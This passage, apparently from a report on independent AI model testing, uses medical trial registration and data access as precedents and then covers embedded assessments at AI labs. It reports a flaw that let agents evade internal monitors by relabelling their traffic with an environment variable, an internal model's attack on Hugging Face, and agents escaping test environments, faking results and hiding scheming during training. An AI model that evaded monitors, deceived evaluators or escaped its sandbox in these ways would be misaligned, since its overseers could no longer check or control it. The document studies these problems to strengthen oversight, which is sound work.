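The start dates are another reason for doubt. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the register did not yet exist. Registering those 18 later could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced how they planned the trials.

The drop in the success rate from 57% to 8% is good evidence that something changed, but the study offers only suggestive evidence about the cause. It would therefore be a mistake to tell AI companies that registration produced the drop.

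### Checking papers against the register

Registration can prevent switched outcomes only if somebody compares the trial's paper with the register. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They accepted any change declared in a trial's paper, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan.

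Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had undeclared discrepancies. Thirteen trials left out at least one main outcome. Researchers reported only 55% of their planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without saying so.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the five journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, though all five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that the papers had broken.

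An undeclared change doesn't prove bias, and the team did not judge whether the changes affected any trial's conclusions. But readers had no warning that the outcomes had changed. Checking each trial took one to seven hours, so a register would probably catch little if nobody read it.

### A law with little enforcement

The first results under the detailed US rules were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked the register in September 2019 and published their findings in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Of the 4,209 trials with results due, sponsors had reported results for 40.9% on time and 63.8% in total.

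The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and hospitals. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial, but DeVito and colleagues found no sign that it had taken any action. In a 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues put the uncollected fines at over $5 billion.

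Enforcement has picked up a little since then. In October 2026, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). In Europe, a study discussed in May found that half of the region's medicine trials breached a new transparency law (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). The European Medicines Agency announced measures to improve trial reporting in July, after 20 health groups had complained.

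The register is still useful when the regulator is passive, because other people can use it to track overdue results, which they couldn't do without knowing which trials had taken place. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public website run from the University of Oxford, tracks overdue trials by sponsor and calculates the fines that the government could have imposed.

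### What registration leaves alone

Registration exposes missing results, but it does not reveal a promotional motive or improve a weak research question. Merck could have truthfully registered ADVANTAGE as a comparison of Vioxx with naproxen without mentioning its marketing division. Parke-Davis could have registered STEPS as a trial with no control group, and the trial would have been just as weak. At most, a register gives outsiders clues like the ones Kang's team searched for.

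Registration might even make a weak study look respectable. Matheson warns that following reporting rules can lend credibility to research that doesn't deserve it, and notes that the commercial writing trade already advertises its compliance. An AI company could gain credibility the same way by registering a test that almost any model would pass. Registration can make an adverse finding more likely to reach the public (q), but it doesn't improve the testers' chance of finding the flaw (d).

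### What a missing AI report would mean

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 models had a serious flaw. Testers found 240 of the flaws (d = 0.8), but the public heard about only 60 of those (q = 0.25). Now suppose each model has one registered test and 90% of the clean results get published.

| What the public sees | Models | With a serious flaw | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adverse report | 60 | 60 | 100% |
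| A clean report | 684 | 54 | 8% |
| A registered test but no report | 256 | 186 | 73% |

A clean report is fairly reassuring, but a registered test with no report is cause for worry. If a system card says only that outsiders tested the model, the reader can't tell which of these happened, and the chance of a flaw stays at 26%.

Without a register, a missing report might also mean that no outsider tested the model. If there were another 1,000 models that no outsider had tested, again with 300 flawed, a reader who found no report on a model would put the chance of a flaw at about 39%. With a register, that reader could check whether the model had been tested, and would put the chance at 73% if it had and 30% if it had not.

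The 73% figure depends heavily on the assumption that developers usually publish clean results. If they left clean results unpublished as often as adverse ones, readers would learn nothing from a missing report, and their estimate would return to 30%. If developers published every clean result, a missing report would always mean a flaw. Developers with clean results therefore have a good reason to publish them, and as more do so, a missing report from any other developer becomes stronger evidence of a flaw.

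A missing report isn't proof of anything in practice, because some reports are just late. Of the 2,487 American trials that missed their legal deadline, 964 had posted results by the time DeVito and colleagues checked. The sensible response to an overdue AI report would be to ask the tester and the developer what happened to it.

Clean reports need a register too, because the 8% figure holds only if each model was tested once. If a developer could commission five separate tests and publish whichever it liked, and each test missed a flaw 20% of the time, a flawed model would have a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.8⁵). If every developer did this, about 22% of the models with a clean report would be flawed. Even if all five tests were honest and competent, readers who saw only one would not know about the other four.

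### Twenty-seven private variants

Something similar has happened on an AI leaderboard, though the stakes were lower because it measures popularity, not safety. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. Developers like to advertise high ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that developers could privately test several unreleased variants and make public only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, a conflict of interest they disclosed.

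They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who sees both scores can keep the higher one, even though the difference was luck. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies with margins of error like those in the experiment, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

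LMArena estimated that even 50 private tests would add only about 11 points if each score rests on 3,000 votes, and said that this gain disappears as people vote on the released model. That is a fair point about a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but it doesn't apply to a safety test run once before release. LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and Singh and colleagues agree that there are valid reasons for private testing.

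*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company may test at once. This would amount to registration with compulsory results. Arena has done about half of this. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. The developer of an unreleased model may still test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw.

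Early-access testing is all about unreleased models, so it resembles the half that Arena has left alone.

### Reporting standards for AI tests

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is closer to a reporting standard than to a register. It proposes that future standards require an evaluation report to state the claim, the kind of tasks, the exact system tested and the budget. The report should also explain how the testers drew out the model's abilities and checked for cheating, refusals and other distortions. Where possible, it should give the expected cost per success, since a model that succeeds one time in 20 may still be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

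All of this would help people understand a report, subject to OpenAI's exception for security and confidentiality. But the list doesn't include recording the plan beforehand or disclosing which other tests took place. Medicine had to deal with the two problems separately, using reporting guidelines to set out what a paper should contain and registers to show which papers to expect. COMPare needed both to find the switched outcomes.

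Turner and colleagues favour going further, with Registered Reports. In this format, a journal reviews the question and methods and makes a preliminary decision on publication before the study begins, so a dull or awkward result can't count against the paper. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, but few major medical journals did. An outside evaluator could adopt a similar rule by promising in advance to publish whatever it finds.

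### "Models change too fast"

Medicine's deadlines would be too long for AI. American sponsors get 21 days to register a trial, which is as long as METR's whole test of GPT-5 took. They get twelve months to report results, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. AI testers would have to register before they got access and report within weeks.

Testers working quickly can still fill in a short form, though. They can also change their plans later, because a register can keep dated amendments. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions of each entry, which is how Goldacre and colleagues could see what researchers had originally promised. When OpenAI sent SecureBio updated configurations on the twelfth day of its test, SecureBio could have recorded the change in a dated amendment.

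AI evaluators already handle some changes this way. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup, so readers could see that a difference in scores might come from the method.

Registration takes time, which is especially burdensome for testers who get only three working days. That is a reason to keep the entry short, and perhaps to let testers reuse a standard plan from one model to the next.

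### Exploratory red-teaming

Red-teamers can't predict which flaw they will find, and requiring them to stick to a registered plan would do harm. An entry made before testing starts could instead record who is testing which model, for how long and with what access, and leave the methods open.

This is enough because a flaw is evidence however the expert found it. But readers can't interpret a finding of no flaws without knowing how many people looked and how many of them reported back.

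Some claims need a plan made in advance. A tester who wants to claim that a model deceives its users less often than its predecessor did should choose the measure before testing. Otherwise the tester could try 14 measures of deception and report only the one that improved. Testers can still report whatever else they notice, as long as they say they noticed it afterwards. COMPare accepted new outcomes in clinical trials on the same condition.

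### Keeping secrets

A public entry could reveal that a new model exists, or let rivals learn what its developer is worried about. It could also spoil the test if the developer or the model learned the questions. These are good reasons to delay publishing the details.

American law already allows something similar for drugs. Sponsors can get official permission to post trial results late for products that the FDA has not yet approved, and DeVito and colleagues found 666 trials with this permission. The trials themselves still appear on the register.

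An AI tester could publish a hash of its test plan, as Anthropic does for unpatched software flaws, and reveal the plan when the model is released. A short plan should include some random characters, because otherwise an outsider could guess the wording and check the guess against the hash.

Publishing a hash of a test plan doesn't force the tester to reveal the plan later. A tester could seal five plans this way and open only the one that worked out. So someone other than the tester and the developer would have to hold the list, date each entry, and publish the number of sealed entries for each model by a fixed date. For classified government tests, the public might only ever get that number, but it would at least show how many results are missing.

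Many testers could not do any of this on their own, because under confidentiality terms like OpenAI's they might need the developer's permission even to register. Testers should get that permission when they sign the access agreement, because neither side knows yet whether the result will be welcome.

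## Independent access and who grants it

A register can show that somebody tested a model and never reported the result, but it can't make a developer allow the test. Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, so AISI had no test to register.

Independent access is access that a developer cannot refuse, narrow or withdraw because it dislikes the likely result. The developer may still object for other reasons, such as a tester's poor security. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can nearly always find a plausible objection, and outsiders can't tell whether that objection is its real reason. So access is independent in practice only if someone else rules on the developer's objections.

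Refusing access can hide flaws even when clean reports are reassuring. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 hypothetical models have a serious flaw. Developers detect 200 of these flaws in their own tests and keep outsiders away from those 200 models. Outsiders test the other 800, find 80 of the remaining 100 flaws (d = 0.8) and publish everything (q = 1). Of the 720 models with a clean report, only 20, or about 3%, are flawed. But the public hears about 80 flaws instead of the 240 that outsiders would have found by testing every model, and all 200 models they never saw are flawed.

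Narrowing the access can do the same damage less visibly. If a developer doesn't let testers examine its internal monitoring, they can't find flaws in it, however good they are.

### How medical researchers got access to trial data

A drug company holds the patient records from its trials, and for a long time it alone decided whether anyone else could reanalyse them. In 2011, Harlan Krumholz and others started the Yale University Open Data Access Project to take that decision away from companies. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers who exposed the STEPS trial, has helped to run the project.

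Yale's first case was Infuse, a bone-growth product that Medtronic sold for spinal surgery. Medtronic handed over its data and paid for the work, but Yale chose two outside teams to analyse the data separately. In 2013 the teams reported that Infuse had no clinically important advantage over a bone graft from the patient's own hip. One team also found that early journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms. In 2014 Johnson & Johnson agreed to let Yale make the final decision on requests for data from its drug trials.

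Researchers have used such schemes less than the founders hoped. *Use of Open Access Platforms for Clinical Trial Data* (Navar and colleagues, 2016) examined three, including Yale's, and found that researchers had requested only about 15% of the more than 3,000 trials available. A company may be more careful if it knows that anyone can check its work, but access produces no findings until someone has the time and money to use it.

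The European Medicines Agency went further in October 2016, when it started publishing the clinical reports that companies submit to get a drug approved. According to the agency's report on the first year, about 3,600 users downloaded documents roughly 80,000 times. Companies could ask the agency to redact commercial secrets, but the agency decided, and it made such redactions on only about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages. AI companies may have more to hide than drug companies do. Still, the figure suggests that companies can end up keeping much less secret when someone else has to agree. Access granted by a regulator can also lapse. The agency suspended most new publication in 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023.

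A company's promise of access is a poor substitute for a right to it. In 2009 Roche promised Cochrane's reviewers the full reports of its trials of Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments were stockpiling. The reviewers did not have them all until 2013. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

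Europe's drug regulator can publish trial reports because companies must submit them to get approval to sell a drug. AI developers need no such approval, so no regulator holds equivalent reports. Trial data also come from completed experiments, whereas an AI tester usually needs to run new experiments.

### Routes with a different gatekeeper

Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary user, but developers' terms often forbid some of what a tester needs to do, so a researcher risks losing their account or being sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith research and auditing that follow established best practices. These protections would let researchers test a released model without asking the developer first. But they wouldn't entitle researchers to access before release, a helpful-only model,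 or a look at how the company uses its own systems.

Researchers might get more access if a third party judged their applications. The EU already does this for social media under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act. A researcher who wants internal data from a very large platform applies to a national regulator, and if the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger its security or confidential information, but the regulator decides. Nothing similar seems to exist for unreleased AI models. When OpenAI invited researchers to apply for early access in 2024, it judged the applications itself.

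### The UK institute and the White House

AISI can't test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. In September 2026 it emerged that AISI may also need the US government's consent.

On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had answered Kelly's questions by publication.

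If the report was right, AISI lost its chance to test these models before release, since they were already public. It is unclear whether AISI tested them afterwards. But the institute did regain access to OpenAI's models. It later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, and it could hardly have done that without OpenAI's help. It is less clear whether AISI's access to Anthropic's models has returned to normal.

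The White House's request fits the June executive order, which envisages giving the US government access before any other partner. A government may reasonably want to be first to learn what a dangerous model can do, and nobody has suggested that the White House feared what AISI would find. But the evidence is still lost, and a developer that wanted to avoid AISI could now cite the White House as its reason.

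### What the law compels

The EU comes closest to granting a right of access. Article 55 of its AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, but developers can do it themselves. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand the access it needs, including to source code. It can use these powers when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse access.

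This power probably doesn't help with early access. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to test a model until it is on sale. Companies that sign the code of practice accept outside evaluation before that point, but signing is voluntary and the code has exceptions.

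American law requires less. The June executive order relies on voluntary agreements, and no federal statute seems to require a developer to admit outside testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two state laws that go further. California's SB 53 makes developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months, but it doesn't give officials the right to check the summary against the model. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The developer picks the auditor, and the audit may not involve testing a model.

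The table compares these routes with embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, staff and records.

| Route | Who lets the tester in | Can the developer refuse? | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for researchers | nobody | no | no |
| Applications to a regulator | the regulator | only if the regulator agrees | none exists for AI |
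| AISI and CAISI | the developer, sometimes with a government's approval | yes | yes |
| European Commission, Article 92 | the Commission | no | doubtful |
| Illinois audit | the developer picks the auditor | not the audit itself | not necessarily |
| Embedded assessment | the developer | yes | yes |

None of these routes yet gives outsiders a clear right to test an unreleased model. Those that reach such models depend on the company's consent, and most of the others start only at release. Charnock and colleagues cite American laws that provide for inspectors at nuclear plants, banks and meat processors, where access isn't left to the company.

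### Four levels of assurance

If developers have to hire auditors, there needs to be a standard for audits, because a company could otherwise buy a very light audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the top level, they could rule out any materially significant deception by the company.

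Brundage and colleagues described the first level as the highest reached in practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They wanted the leading companies to aim soon for the second level, which involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The scale is useful because "independently audited" could otherwise mean almost anything. It would also let readers see how much of a clean report depends on the developer's honesty. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit's findings should expire when their assumptions stop being true. A safety certificate with no expiry conditions would be misleading, because those assumptions could become false within days if the company changes the model.

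### METR's first embedded assessment

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access for a study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Each provided its most capable internal models, along with the models' raw chain of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic also let one METR employee spend three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. It found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. One was that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads as it runs) relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitors ignored it.

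METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who could only send requests to the model could not have found it, because it was in the company's systems and not in the model. One person working for three weeks can't have covered much, but the findings show that even a small embedded assessment can catch problems that conventional testing misses.

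### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face was the second embedded assessment. OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days in its offices, from July 29 to July 31. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. OpenAI also raised their limit on GPT-5.6 Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which they needed to read the transcripts. A developer that wanted only a quick endorsement would have had little reason to extend the visit or raise the limit.

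But the investigators could not run the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating it was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing how the model would behave in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also note two subjects that were outside the investigation's scope: OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

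The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data.

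### "Employee-like access"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman matched this on September 12, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that Altman spoke of desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish.

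Ten days later OpenAI published a vaguer statement saying that outside groups would assess models during training as well as before launch, and that they might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. It named no partners and set no access terms. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) covers the four areas and seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI listed the same day. One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems assessors find before the findings are published.

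Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for holding Altman to his word. It argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

Some evidence for this comes from training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's explicit mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also warn that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view, because the model stops stating its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Someone who tests only the released model would see a low rate of these signs and could not know that it had once been high.

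### The November pilots

On November 16 OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside them). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought all four were good choices.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it.

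METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI selected the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and can sample checkpoints and read monitoring records. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

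Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read selected tests, many transcripts and some of OpenAI's safety arguments. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

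| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | March 2026 | July 2026 | announced November 2026 | December 2026 |
| Length | three weeks | six days on site | four months | six weeks |
| Outside staff | one | three | six | not stated |
| Subject | monitoring of internal agents | the Hugging Face attack | subversion by models | internal alignment tests |
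| An important limit | covered only some of the monitoring | could not run the main model | needs approval to talk to most staff | cannot publish results on internal-only models |

### Complaints about scope

The pilots immediately drew criticism. NPR reported that Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

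Apollo also complained about its access. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent a definitive result.

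OpenAI describes this as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027.

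Both sides seem to be right. Four months inside the company with training checkpoints is much more access than evaluators had a year earlier, and no law required OpenAI to offer it. But it is plainly less than Altman promised, since employees don't normally need clearance to talk to a colleague. The list of approved staff is probably the most damaging restriction. The employee with the most useful information may not be on it, and after the October dismissals that person may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation.

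### What the assessors may tell readers

OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information from their reports, including evidence behind their conclusions. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Both organisations may tell readers how the redactions affect their conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable because an informal remark may be wrong. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

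Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Such a model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so the public could miss the kind of finding that led to these pilots. The complete report will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of OpenAI's managers. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

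The access still isn't independent, because OpenAI can refuse or narrow it for any reason. But Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If Transluce asks for certain training records and OpenAI refuses, readers will know that the assessment had little chance of finding a flaw that only those records would reveal. This improves on ordinary early access, where readers usually can't tell whether a test that found no flaws was capable of finding them.

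Charnock and colleagues go further, suggesting that developers grant any request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should share with the evaluator. But to ease developers' worries about their reputations, they also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the findings are published. This would undo much of the benefit, because a developer could host an assessment and then withdraw if it expected a bad result. Readers would at least need to know that it had withdrawn.

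### Security

The best reason for a developer to deny outsiders access is that they might leak something or have it stolen from them. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents of this kind. In March attackers found a researcher's badly secured server, stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks before METR cut them off. In May hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. During that period METR had accidentally left a database containing some output from sensitive models open to a possible exploit. METR believes the attackers did not get any of that output.

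Evaluators with access to several companies' unreleased models are an obvious target, and they can't afford a large developer's security team. Embedded assessments reduce this risk by letting evaluators work on the developer's devices, so no credentials have to leave the building. However, evaluators working in a developer's office may overhear confidential information. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, controls on what evaluators take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They point out that an evaluator under such rules might be less of a risk than an employee who can go straight to a rival.

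Technical protections may eventually help too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods for keeping the developer's model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests secret from the developer. Keeping the tests secret matters because a developer that knows them could train its model to pass.

Security is therefore a good reason to control how testers work, but a much weaker reason to let the developer choose them, since someone else could set the security requirements and check which testers meet them.

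### Cost and scarce expertise

Embedded assessors need vetting, equipment, supervision and busy engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh these burdens, partly because much of the work resembles bringing in a new employee. An incident can be far more disruptive. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

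The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. METR carried out the pilot at Anthropic, took part in the inquiry at OpenAI and is now one of the four groups in OpenAI's new program. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may have to move staff from pre-release testing to embedded work. At OpenAI, three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable.

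A legal right for anyone to demand access would therefore achieve little at first, because few people could use it well. Yale's experience with trial data suggests the same. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and letting organisations combine their expertise. This would help, but it takes years to train people to understand these systems as well as the developers do.

### Who pays the auditor

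More auditors will help little if they depend on the companies they audit. In September Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. According to Constantin, Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code, and in January it bought Faculty, the London company leading the evaluation work. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet.

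Anthropic deserves credit for saying this, but the conflict of interest remains, because an evaluator with a billion-dollar contract has a strong reason not to lose it. Constantin says that in Europe, by contrast, the bodies that certify products have no commercial stake in them. This slightly overstates their independence, since manufacturers of medical devices, for example, generally choose and pay their certifiers.

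Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. They also recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgently looking for other ways to pay for audits.

One alternative has done well in a randomised experiment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a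 central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's intentions, and rechecking an AI evaluation would take far more skill. But auditors from the same profession as before became much more honest when the factories stopped choosing and paying them. The factories also couldn't turn them away, because the state required the audits.

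## A program design that could produce evidence

An AI developer could agree to changes much like the ones the researchers made in Gujarat. Suppose it is about to release a new model and wants to know whether its safeguards against biological misuse hold. This example is hypothetical, as are any numbers without a source. Most of its parts come from existing standards, contracts or proposals. The exceptions are a lottery among qualified testers and the use of planted flaws to score them, neither of which seems to be current practice in pre-release testing.

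### The claim and what would refute it

Constantin reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidance for outside assessors defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. "Our safeguards are robust," for example, is too vague for any result to contradict. A safety claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits.

The developer in the example could claim that a graduate biologist and a competent programmer could not find a universal jailbreak for dangerous biological requests if each spent 100 hours attacking the released model through an ordinary account.

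An outside body chooses 30 requests and keeps them secret. A universal jailbreak here means a method that gets usable answers to at least 15 of them. The claim fails if the testers find such a method and a second team can repeat it. A method that works on only five requests would not refute the claim, but the testers would still have to report it.

The attacker in the claim matters as much as the threshold. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires evaluators to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. For model theft, a different danger, it describes attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The pair in the example is far weaker, so a clean result would not show that the safeguards could stop a well-funded group. A developer can still choose a weak attacker, but readers will see that choice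 in the claim.

### The register entry

The outside body publishes an entry before testing starts. It seals the 30 requests by publishing a hash of the list.

| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Two people with 100 hours each will not find a universal jailbreak for biology |
| Refuting result | Usable answers to 15 of the 30 sealed requests, by a method a second team can repeat |
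| Use of the result | The developer will rely on it when deciding whether to release the model |
| Commercial interest | A clean result would help sell the model to drug companies |
| Version | Hashes of the weights, classifiers and system prompt, plus settings and tools |
| Attacker | A graduate biologist and a programmer with an ordinary account |
| Testers' access | Ordinary account, helpful-only model, chain of thought, some internal data |
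| Budget | 200 hours of attacks in total, with a stated limit on tokens |
| Scoring | Two biologists grade answers without knowing which version produced them |
| Validity checks | Faulty software, deliberate underperformance, mistaken refusals |
| Choices that favour the developer | No attacker with more time or a larger team |
| Testers and payment | Drawn by lottery, paid from a pooled fund, with recent payments from the developer listed |
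| Dates | Start, end and deadline for the report |
| Changes | Dated amendments |

Most of the technical fields come from OpenAI's playbook. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on a Canadian government website, adds that evaluators should state their intent and whether they have typical, specialised or malicious users in mind.

The commercial fields come from medicine. Matheson proposed a checklist for drug-trial authors to fill in, covering who instigated the research, who financed it, what the manufacturer had recently paid the participants, and which design choices might favour the product. He also wanted a "frank statement of the commercial relevance of the research". An AI developer may dislike writing that a clean result would help its sales. But that is true of nearly every safety test before a launch, and disclosing it would be less awkward if every entry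 had the same field.

### Choosing testers by lottery

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes companies engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This flexibility is useful, but it lets the company with the most to lose from an adverse finding decide when and how deeply assessors test.

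The EU code defines independence more strictly. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The developer still appoints the evaluator.

In the example, the outside body keeps a pool of ten qualified teams. It could borrow its entry requirements from the code, under which an applicant needs a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a widely used evaluation method they developed, or three years' work in a related field. Teams also need good information security and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The body draws one team for the main test and another to check its findings and retest any repairs. The developer can object to a team over a security problem or conflict of interest, but the outside body rules on the objection.

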